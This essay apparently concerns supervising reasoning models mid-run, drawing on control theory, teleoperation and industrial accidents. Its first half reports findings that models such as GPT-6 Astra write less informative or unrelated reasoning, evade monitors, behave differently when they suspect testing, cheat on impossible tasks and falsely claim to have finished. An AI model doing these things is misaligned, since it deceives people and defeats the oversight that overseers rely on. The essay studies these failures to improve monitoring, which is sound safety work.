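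Other tests used impossible coding tasks, which a model could pass only by cheating, and maths and physics problems with very few routes to a solution. For the maths and physics problems, the monitor had to find evidence that the model had taken one of the known routes. These maths and physics tests are the closest to the treasurer's situation, because nothing has gone wrong and the monitor is just trying to follow the work.

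Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that saw only the chain of thought, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues included the actions-only condition partly to estimate how much monitorability would remain if the chain of thought disappeared completely, so it is the most direct evidence available on how much would be lost. They concluded that monitorability is generally quite low when a monitor sees only actions or short chains of thought.

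They were fairly optimistic about longer chains of thought, because monitorability generally rose with length and developers can often choose the length. For example, a developer could use a smaller model at a higher reasoning effort. This would give similar results and be much easier to monitor, but would cost more to run. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped considerably in many tests, although this happens too late to steer the original run.

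These results warrant some caution because OpenAI staff designed the tests, and OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three outside ones. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, which reads long traces much faster than a person can, so people might learn far less from the same trace.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI ran an updated version of these tests on Astra, the model's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw only the model's actions did better. But OpenAI counts only two of the five tests with the largest gains as a clear improvement in how openly the model accounts for its answers.

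Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, especially at medium effort. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap was much smaller among the longer ones, so the advice to let models reason at length still partly works.

In two tests the gap remained even at longer lengths. In one, the models diagnosed patients from case files, some of which included the patient's own opinion of what was wrong. The opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but its chain of thought contained a plausible medical argument that looked independent of the opinion, so a reader would have missed what had changed the answer. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

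AISI also found Astra's compressed style harder to read. AISI could generally follow the reasoning, but more phrases had no clear meaning. There was preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, when a person has the most work to check.

Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking at chain-of-thought controllability, the ability to shape its own written reasoning on request. OpenAI measures this by pairing ordinary test questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%.

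In one example, OpenAI asked three models a history question and told them to think about anything else. In their reasoning, the two older models discussed the instruction and then the question anyway. Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and still answered correctly. It presumably recalled the answer without reasoning, so the text of its reasoning had nothing to do with the result.

Unlike a missing trace, this leaves the supervisor with text to read but less reason to believe it. This affects everyone who relies on the text, including the company's own monitors. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought and presented this as reassuring evidence about monitoring, but the reassurance lasted only about six months.

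A more controllable model may still not write more openly when told to, for example if the treasurer asks it to list every figure it relies on. OpenAI tried something similar by prompting Astra to be more monitorable on impossible coding tasks. Astra didn't seem able to do so, although it could make itself less monitorable.

In tests by OpenAI and AISI, recent models could sometimes evade monitors that earlier models could not. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra about a monitor led it to write less. OpenAI also tested for steganography, here meaning hiding the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text, and found no sign that Astra can do this. So when a task is too hard for Astra to do without writing, its trace probably still contains the important steps. On easier tasks, like the history question, the trace may contain anything or be empty.

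These figures describe Astra as it stood in September, not OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, whose system card (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026) was published in November. Reports on other companies' models suggest a similar trend. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude from pre-release testing that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

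### The argument over Astra

Soon after the release, AI safety researchers said publicly that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that recommended developers measure and report how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. He warned against a race into unmonitorability, and three days after the release he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). So he and the researchers both accept that something has been lost, but they disagree about what caused it and how much it matters in a model that may be better behaved.

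*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes models that may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. OpenAI defends the release in essentially the same way. In a simulation, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI also stresses that its worst monitoring results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

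This defence relies on OpenAI's count of misbehaviour, which came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought. OpenAI's other tests show that such monitors detect less in Astra than in Sol, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Actions probably don't show everything a monitor needs. Deleting data or switching off a safeguard is visible in the actions, and monitors that see only actions did better on Astra. But that comparison is weaker evidence for quieter failures, such as a model that deliberately does a poor job or bases a budget on a made-up figure. OpenAI points out that in these cases a monitor without the reasoning can struggle to distinguish bad intent from an honest mistake.

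Astra's awareness of testing makes the evidence harder to interpret. Its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses any suspicions the model didn't write down. Apollo also found high rates of this awareness in its own tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour there weren't substantial evidence either way.

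The cause of the loss is disputed, and it determines whether companies could avoid the loss by choosing a different design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth. If the loops caused the loss, a company could leave them out.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in chain-of-thought controllability. That claim doesn't cover Astra's ability to work without writing, which recurrent depth would be expected to improve. OpenAI also reports that the two abilities rose together, and it was still investigating why when it released the model.

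Two months later it published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, both worked on it. The researchers looked at how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one, as indirect indicators of monitorability. Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without text, as did lower perplexity in the base model (the model before it learns to reason at length). Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

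Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *i*-th actual token a probability of $p_i$, then over *N* tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Nearly everything developers do in the first stage of training is meant to lower this number. draganover gathered further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and wants every leading company to publish how the two are related in its own models.

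OpenAI describes its two indicators as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If so, a company could refuse to use recurrent depth and still lose monitorability by building better models. That would fit with AISI's finding that the trend extends beyond OpenAI. Growing intelligence looks like a more convincing explanation than Astra's design alone, although recurrent depth could well make the problem worse.

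The study also revises a December 2025 finding by Guan and colleagues that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale they could then examine. In Astra, unlike in earlier models, chain-of-thought controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by rewarding or punishing the chain of thought directly. Findings on this subject, both reassuring and alarming, seem to go out of date quickly.

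### Whether the trace ever showed everything

There is good evidence that chains of thought were never a reliable record, so a sceptic might say that this loss doesn't matter much. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so a supervisor who treated the traces as complete would usually have been wrong.

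Guan and colleagues reply that a trace can be useful without being complete. A monitor has to answer a particular question, such as whether the model cheated, and their results show that it does this much better with the trace than without it. For the treasurer, the single line "rent: £4,800 a month" would be enough, without a full account of how the model works.

A model can copy an answer from a hint without any written reasoning, which also helps explain the hint results. Guan and colleagues found something similar in tests where the tools a model needed had failed. Some models claimed to have finished the task anyway, with no sign of the deception in their chain of thought. The researchers suggest that such a lie is too simple to need planning.

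The old evidence that traces are incomplete makes the new trend more worrying. Traces were always least reliable for things that a model could do without writing, and AISI's maths results suggest that the range of such things is growing quickly. A task that took GPT-5.6 Sol a page of written reasoning may take Astra none. The sceptic is right that traces were never complete, but they may now be losing the reasoning that models used to have to write down, which is what made them useful.

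There is some evidence that training can reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing chains of thought that are informative about its own output. The reward is based on mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

*H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. A chain about sunlight on a desk would score close to zero, because reading it doesn't help predict the answer. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy one.

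The researchers tried the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable in different ways, for example because training had compressed them or had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. Monitors also got better at predicting unsafe responses from ordinary models. These were test models, though, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a model that can do maths that would take a student half an hour without writing anything down.

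OpenAI is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without teaching models to hide their reasoning. It has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds other ways to show that its models behave well. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but according to 凤凰网 it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Better reasoning traces would help OpenAI's monitors straight away, but would help the treasurer only if OpenAI also let her, or the firm that supplies her software, read them.

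## What a late or blind correction costs

A correction may do little good even when the model follows it perfectly, because it came too late or because the sender had misjudged what the model was doing. Control engineers have studied both problems in much simpler systems, where they can calculate the resulting harm exactly.

They start from the feedback loop, in which a person measures something, compares the measurement with what they want, acts on the difference, and measures again to see the effect. The treasurer goes through this loop when she reads a progress update, notices the wrong rent, types a correction and looks at the next update. The loop is closed as long as she keeps using new measurements to decide what to do, and open if she acts without looking.

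### What a gauge can reveal

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave exact definitions of two properties that decide whether such a loop can work. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its measured outputs. It is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to any desired state. (This has nothing to do with chain-of-thought controllability.)

Take a water tank whose state consists of two numbers, the level in centimetres and the net inflow, which is how many centimetres the level rises each minute. Every minute the net inflow adds to the level, and the net inflow itself stays the same unless an operator changes it:

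$$x_t=\begin{pmatrix}\text{level}\\ \text{net inflow}\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $u_t$ is the operator's action, *B* specifies which part of the state that action changes, $y_t$ is the gauge reading, and *C* specifies which part of the state the gauge measures.

If the gauge measures the level and the operator leaves the valve alone, two readings are enough to work out the net inflow. When the level rises from 50 to 53 in a minute, the net inflow must be 3 per minute. But if the only instrument is a flow meter that reads a steady 3, the operator can't work out the level however long they watch, because the reading would be the same at 50 or 500.

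Kalman's test gives the same answer without any readings. It stacks *C* on top of *CA* and counts the independent rows, a number that mathematicians call the rank:

$$\text{level gauge: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{rank 2}\qquad\qquad \text{flow meter: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{rank 1}$$

The state consists of two unknown numbers, so the operator needs two independent facts to recover it. Two readings of the level gauge provide them. Every reading of the flow meter gives the same fact, so the operator can't recover the state from that meter alone, however often or carefully they read it.

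The test for controllability is similar but puts *B* and *AB* side by side. If the operator has a valve that changes the net inflow, the rank is 2 and the operator can reach any combination of level and inflow. If the operator can only pour in buckets of water, the rank is 1, because buckets raise the level but don't change the net inflow.

An operator who wants to bring the tank from 50 cm to a steady 60 cm can use the valve to raise the net inflow by 4 and, a minute later, cut it by 7. The level goes from 50 to 53 to 60 and stays there. If the operator has the same valve but only a flow meter, the tank is just as controllable, but they can't calculate the first move. If the level is really 40 cm, the same two moves leave the tank steady at the wrong height.

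Mid-turn steering gives the treasurer something like the valve. A reasoning summary that leaves out the rent is more like the flow meter, and she could read such summaries for the whole twenty minutes without finding the mistake. Nobody has equations like these for a reasoning model, so Kalman's test can't be run on one. But watching for longer probably still won't help if what a person can see doesn't depend on the thing that is wrong.

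People can manage with surprisingly few readings if they are readings of the right thing. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had three friends at a computer screen move a simulated block with a pair of simulated fingers. They did not seem to do worse when they saw the scene only intermittently, or when they were given no information about speed. Presumably they worked out the speed from successive positions, as the operator with the level gauge works out the inflow.

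### Why delay calls for smaller or rarer corrections

Delay causes trouble even when the gauge measures the right thing. Suppose the tank's level is 10 cm too low. Each minute the operator adds or removes water according to the gauge, and no water flows in or out otherwise. The table gives the distance from the target each minute, in centimetres.

| Reading and correction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
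|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading, full correction | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One minute old, full correction | −10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Two minutes old, full correction | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +20 | +10 | −10 |
| One minute old, a quarter of the correction | −10 | −7.5 | −5 | −3.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| One minute old, full correction every other minute | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

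If the reading is one minute old, the operator fixes the level at once, still sees the old shortfall, and fixes it again. The tank then swings between too full and too empty forever. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings grow. The operator can prevent this by correcting only part of the error each time, or by making the full correction and then waiting for the gauge to catch up.

If the reading is *d* minutes old and the operator corrects a fraction *k* of the visible error every minute, the swings die out only if

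$$0<k<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

The limit is 1 for a delay of one minute, about 0.62 for two minutes and about 0.15 for ten. An operator with a ten-minute delay who keeps correcting every minute has to make very small corrections, and will be slow to respond to new problems. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* treats this as a limit on bandwidth, meaning how fast a disturbance can change before the loop can't keep up, and supports the analysis with an experiment in which a person tracked a target in real time.

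The treasurer could make the same mistake as the tank operator. Suppose she types "cut another £5,000 from running costs", sees no change because the message is still in the queue, and types it again. The model could reasonably cut £10,000. Typing "the rent is quarterly" twice would be harmless, because it states a fact and doesn't ask for a change relative to the current budget. When a correction may arrive late, it seems safer for her to describe the result she wants than the adjustment.

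### Move and wait

In the early 1960s, some engineers suspected that a transmission delay would make it impossible to operate a robot arm from far away. This mattered for work on the Moon, because a signal relayed by satellite takes five or six seconds to get there and back.

Sheridan and Ferrell tested the idea on a simple manipulation task at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963). Operators had to grasp a small block using a pair of remotely controlled fingers that could move in two directions and grip. They could see the fingers clearly, but their commands took effect either immediately or after a delay of 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Ferrell also studied more complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965).

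The operators could do the work, and most of them found the same method without instruction. They made a move, stopped, waited to see where the fingers had ended up, and then made another. Engineers call this move-and-wait. The operator makes each move open-loop, meaning without feedback, then closes the loop by waiting to see the result.

Operators waited so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a formula for the completion time. With the terms that contain the delay collected at the end, it is

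$$t = t_r+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_{m,i}+t_{w,i}\right)+N\,t_r+t_g+(N+1)\,t_d$$

where *N* is the number of moves, $t_r$ is the operator's reaction time, $t_{m,i}$ and $t_{w,i}$ are the length of each move and of the pause after it, $t_g$ is the time to grasp the object, and $t_d$ is the delay. On a task that takes eight moves, every extra second of delay adds nine seconds. Harder tasks take more moves. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose with the logarithm of the distance to cover divided by the margin for error, so precise work suffers most.

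Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, checked these results under Sheridan's supervision with a mechanical arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the operator's picture by 3.5 seconds by threading a video tape through two recorders. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told about it. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long, and the time again rose linearly with the number of waits. When the students fitted the plate, a tighter hole made a clear difference to the final positioning with the delay but little difference without it.

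Black also noticed that the delay made it harder for his students to tell what was going on. The television picture gave a poor sense of depth, so without the delay they wiggled the peg around the target until they could tell where it was. This was hopeless when each look took 3.5 seconds. A person steering a reasoning model loses a similar ability to check things by quick trial and error when the model takes minutes to answer each question.

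The worst moments in Black's trials combined delay with a missing measurement, since the students couldn't feel what the arm was touching. Sometimes they pressed it so hard against the table that it could only move upwards, and nothing on the screen made this obvious. They might then move and wait several times before they found out why the arm was stuck.

In a Japanese experiment in 1999, operators on the ground controlled a robot arm on a satellite with a delay of about seven seconds. *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues, 2004) reports that they completed all the tasks without seeing the camera pictures, using a joystick that let them feel the contact forces. One task was to slide a peg along a surface and into a hole with 0.4 mm of clearance. But they had to work slowly. A safety limit held the arm to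 two millimetres a second, and longer delays required more damping to keep the system stable, which made the joystick feel sticky.

People start using the move-and-wait method at much shorter delays than these. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) observed it at NASA at delays of a quarter of a second or more. In robotic surgery, many participants still use it at 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, according to *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability via brain activity*. Pennington's operators took longer as the delay grew but aligned their target just as accurately, so the method mostly preserves accuracy by taking more time.

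People can slow down to stay accurate despite a delay only if they have the time. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people steered a robot arm along a path. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, they began to pause between moves, which preserved their accuracy. When they had to keep a set pace, their accuracy fell substantially beyond that delay, and some couldn't finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

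Engineers have found ways around some of the waiting. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews several, including displays that predict what the machine will do. Another remedy is to let the machine handle the quick adjustments itself. McCandlish gave his simulated fingers three automatic routines for fiddly steps such as finding the hole and lowering the block into it, and the person only had to choose when to start each one. This had some advantages when direct control was difficult. A reasoning model takes this arrangement much further. It can reopen a file or rerun a calculation without asking anyone, and the person is left to correct the larger decisions.

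These arms more or less stay put while the operator waits, although Black's students struggled to hold their hands still for 3.5 seconds, and he recommended a brake that would lock the arm in position. A reasoning model, however, keeps working. If the treasurer sends a correction and waits to see its effect, the model may meanwhile add more work to the old mistake. To move and wait with a reasoning model, she needs a checkpoint, the equivalent of Black's brake. A checkpoint is a planned point at which work stops or is saved so that someone can inspect, correct or resume it.

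### How often to check

Checkpoints take time too, so it isn't obvious how many a run should have. Suppose a run has 60 steps, each with a 2% chance of a wrong turn that spoils everything after it. Each checkpoint takes as long as two steps. If it reveals a wrong turn, the model goes back to the previous checkpoint and redoes the steps since then.

A stretch of *n* steps comes out right with probability $0.98^n$, so on average the model needs $1/0.98^n$ attempts at it. If the checks are perfect, the expected cost of the whole run is

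$$\frac{60}{n}\times\frac{n+2}{0.98^{\,n}}$$

With a single check at the end, the expected total is about 208 steps, because only 30% of full attempts are right and each failure throws away all 60 steps. With a check every ten steps, the total falls to about 88. With a check after every step, it rises to about 184, because the model loses very little work but checking takes twice as long as the work. Among equally spaced checks, one every ten steps gives the lowest total.

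The argument so far favors frequent checkpoints, within reason, but it depends heavily on the checks being good. Suppose the person checking can see only the model's actions and catches half of the bad stretches. Of 100 full attempts, about 30 are right and 70 are wrong. A check at the end sends back 35 of the wrong ones and passes the other 35, as well as the 30 right ones, so a result that passes is right only about 46% of the time.

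More checks barely improve this. A ten-step stretch that passes is right about 90% of the time, but the run needs six of them in a row, and the chance of that is about 53%. In general, if a check catches a share *c* of bad stretches and never rejects a good one, the chance that the accepted result is right is

$$\left(\frac{0.98^{\,n}}{0.98^{\,n}+(1-c)\left(1-0.98^{\,n}\right)}\right)^{60/n}$$

| Bad stretches caught | One check at the end | A check every 10 steps | A check after every step |
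|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 steps, always right | 88 steps, always right | 184 steps, always right |
| 90% | 169 steps, 81% right | 86 steps, 88% right | 183 steps, 88% right |
| Half | 96 steps, 46% right | 79 steps, 53% right | 182 steps, 54% right |

A person who catches 90% of errors and checks once, at the end, gets a better result than someone who catches half of them and checks after every step. The second person's work also takes slightly longer. Frequent checks limit how much work an error can spoil, but do little about errors the checker can't see.

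The step counts in the bottom row are misleading. With one final check, the expected number of steps drops from 208 to 96 when the checker gets worse, only because the checker sends less work back. A company that tracked only speed would conclude that its reviews had become more efficient.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Real models can correct themselves, as the strongest ones did in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues. If a model repaired half of its own wrong turns before they did any harm, the risk per step would fall to 1%. With perfect checks, checking once at the end would then use about 113 steps and checking every ten steps about 80, so the extra checkpoints would save 34 steps instead of 120. Interruptions can also cause errors, which is another reason to check less often than the formula suggests. Some models, for example, gave up on the problem when Wu and colleagues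 hurried them.

The arithmetic also holds only if the model can redo any stretch of work, and it can't unsend an email. Evenly spaced checks are therefore a poor plan for most office work. The treasurer would do better to have the model stop after it has read the documents that the rest of the work depends on, and again just before it deletes the post or contacts anyone.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that errors are independent. If the model misread the lease because the lease is badly worded, it may well misread it again on the second attempt, and redoing the stretch wastes time until someone supplies the right figure. A checker's mistakes can repeat too. In the calculation, nobody looks at a stretch again once it has passed, but suppose the treasurer re-examined all the earlier work at each of the six checks. If each look had a separate 50% chance of revealing an error from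 the first stretch, she would miss it all six times in only one run out of 64, but if the summaries never mention the rent, she will miss it all six times in every run.

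## Accidents in which operators could not see the true state

Operators in other fields have been in the treasurer's position for decades, with far more at stake. Four especially well-documented accidents happened at a nuclear power station, at an oil refinery, on an electricity grid and on a cruise ship. In each, operators had working controls and time to act, but they didn't use the controls, or used them the wrong way, because their displays gave them a false picture of what was happening. The false picture lasted a little over an hour in one case and about 33 hours in another.

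The displays misled people in four ways, and a reasoning summary could mislead the treasurer in similar ways. These analogies suggest faults to look for, but they aren't evidence of how often summaries have them.

### Three Mile Island: a command mistaken for a position

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let out excess pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped through it. Reactor fuel stays hot even after a shutdown and has to stay under water, but the leak eventually uncovered much of the core.

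The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the control room lamp for this valve showed only that a signal had been sent to close it. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed.

No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core. The operators judged the amount of water from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. That normally works, but the leak was at the top of this tank. Water moved towards the leak while steam formed elsewhere in the system, so the tank filled up even as the system as a whole lost water. The operators concluded that they had too much water and cut the emergency supply, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

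The leak went on for more than two hours. Other readings pointed to it, but the operators trusted the lamp instead. Some of the relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones.

The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve on the same line, called a block valve. Their emergency procedure didn't state that the leak would continue unless they did. The President's Commission concluded that, even with the relief valve stuck open, the core would have survived if nobody had reduced the flow of emergency water. Intervening on the basis of a false picture therefore did more harm than not intervening at all, and anyone who steers a reasoning model on a hunch runs the same risk.

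A very similar incident had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The incident had no serious consequences because the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power. The manufacturer and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do before the accident at Three Mile Island.

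After Three Mile Island, the regulator required plants to show the actual position of these valves in the control room. It also required instruments to warn operators when the core might be losing its cooling.

A line in a reasoning summary such as "Updating the rent to £4,800 a quarter" is like the lamp. It tells the treasurer what the model intends to do, but the model might then change the rent line and leave the old figure in the annual total, or fail to save the file. OpenAI's "accepted" notice for a correction is even more like the lamp, since it confirms that a message has joined a queue. The figures in the saved spreadsheet correspond to the valve's position, and the treasurer needs to see them to know what has changed.

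### Texas City: a reading outside its range

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The 170-foot (52-metre) tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

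The tower's level instrument covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) later worked out the true levels, and CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) sets them against what the operators saw:

| Time | Reading, as a share of the instrument's range | Height this implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11.50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
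| 12.42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1.04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

An instrument stuck at the top of its range might at least have made someone suspicious. This reading fell as the tower filled, and the reason lies in how the instrument worked. It had a solid body hanging in the liquid, and it inferred the level from how strongly the liquid pushed that body upwards. Once the liquid covered the body completely, a further rise made no difference. From then on, the upward push depended only on the liquid's density. The CSB's test results fit a simple rule:

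$$\text{reading}\approx 100\%\times\frac{s}{0.705}$$

Here *s* is the liquid's specific gravity, its density relative to that of water. At 300°F, roughly the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, *s* was about 0.55, and the rule gives 78 per cent. The reading was falling because the furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the gauge was in effect tracking temperature instead of level. Technicians should have set the gauge for the liquid in the tower, but nobody had updated its data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

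The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right to him.

The operator could have worked out that the level reading was wrong. His system showed about 20,000 barrels a day going into the tower and about 4,100 coming out. The outflow figure was also false, and probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the displayed figures implied a net gain of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 27,800 gallons an hour. The tower held about 910 gallons per foot of height, so if all the extra liquid stayed in it, the level was rising by about 30 feet an hour.

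In Kalman's terms, the instruments provided enough information to work out the level, given a rough starting point. But the two flows were on separate screens, the software didn't calculate the balance, and BP hadn't trained its operators to calculate it themselves.

The backups failed too. One high-level alarm sounded at 3.09 a.m. and stayed on throughout, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during startups, so they learned nothing new from it. A separate alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but didn't, which the operator took as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years.

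The instrument was already reading too low during the night, when it showed 99 per cent, or 8.95 feet, and the real level was 13.3 feet. The error then grew from the restart at 9.51 a.m. until the explosion at 1.20 p.m., about three and a half hours later.

To correct the problem, the operators had to stop the feed or open a valve that sent liquid to storage. The board operator began opening the valve at 12.42 p.m. because he was worried about the lack of outflow, although he still didn't know the tower was overfilling. Liquid began to leave at 12.59, and by 1.02 the outflow matched the inflow.

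By then this correction had a harmful side effect. Nobody had stopped the feed, and the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming liquid in a heat exchanger. The extra heat helped make the contents expand and boil, and they spilled over the top at 1.14. If he had opened the same valve two hours earlier, he would probably have prevented the accident.

The CSB recommended that the refinery give its towers several level indicators and automatic controls against overfilling, and design its screens to show clearly whether inflow and outflow balance. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the board counted 25 of its 26 recommendations as successfully closed. Some of the biggest changes limited the harm an overflow could do. For example, new industry guidance banned lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, because all 15 people killed were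 in or near trailers.

In December 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during a startup because a level transmitter had failed, even though it was newly installed.

A progress display for a reasoning model can also have a limited range. Suppose the treasurer sees "Step 8 of 10: finalising the budget". The display can show any step from 1 to 10, but none of these would show that the plan rests on the wrong rent. The display becomes more reassuring as the error spreads. If the analogy holds, showing the £4,800 a quarter from the lease beside the £57,600 a year in the budget would be like putting both flows on one screen. The treasurer could then find the problem with a moment's arithmetic.

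### The 2003 blackout: silence mistaken for health

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines when they short-circuited against trees it had failed to trim, according to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines. Soon after 4 p.m. the Sammis-Star line also failed, closing a major path for power into northern Ohio from the east. Lines in neighbouring areas couldn't carry the extra load, and the failures spread across eight US states and into Canada.

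FirstEnergy's control room relied on a program that gave visible and audible notice of events on the system, according to IT World Canada. The program stopped working shortly after 2.14 p.m. because of a bug that, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), was in four million lines of code. The operators' screens did not show that the program had stopped, and the lack of new alarms looked the same as normal operation.

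The operators did have some signs of trouble. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, records that one FirstEnergy operator was worried about low voltages as early as 1:13 p.m. and asked for support. But the dispatchers said the voltages were low but in line with past ones.

For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the alarm system had failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about problems with the servers but didn't tell the operators what those problems meant for the alarms. Other grid organisations phoned about trouble on the lines, but the operators discounted the calls because their own out-of-date information showed nothing wrong.

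The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. That would have meant deliberately cutting off customers, which an operator needs strong evidence to do, so the loss of the alarms made the most useful correction especially hard to justify. The treasurer faces a mild version of this problem. She might send a short correction on a hunch, but she would want a better reason to stop a run and throw away fifteen minutes of work.

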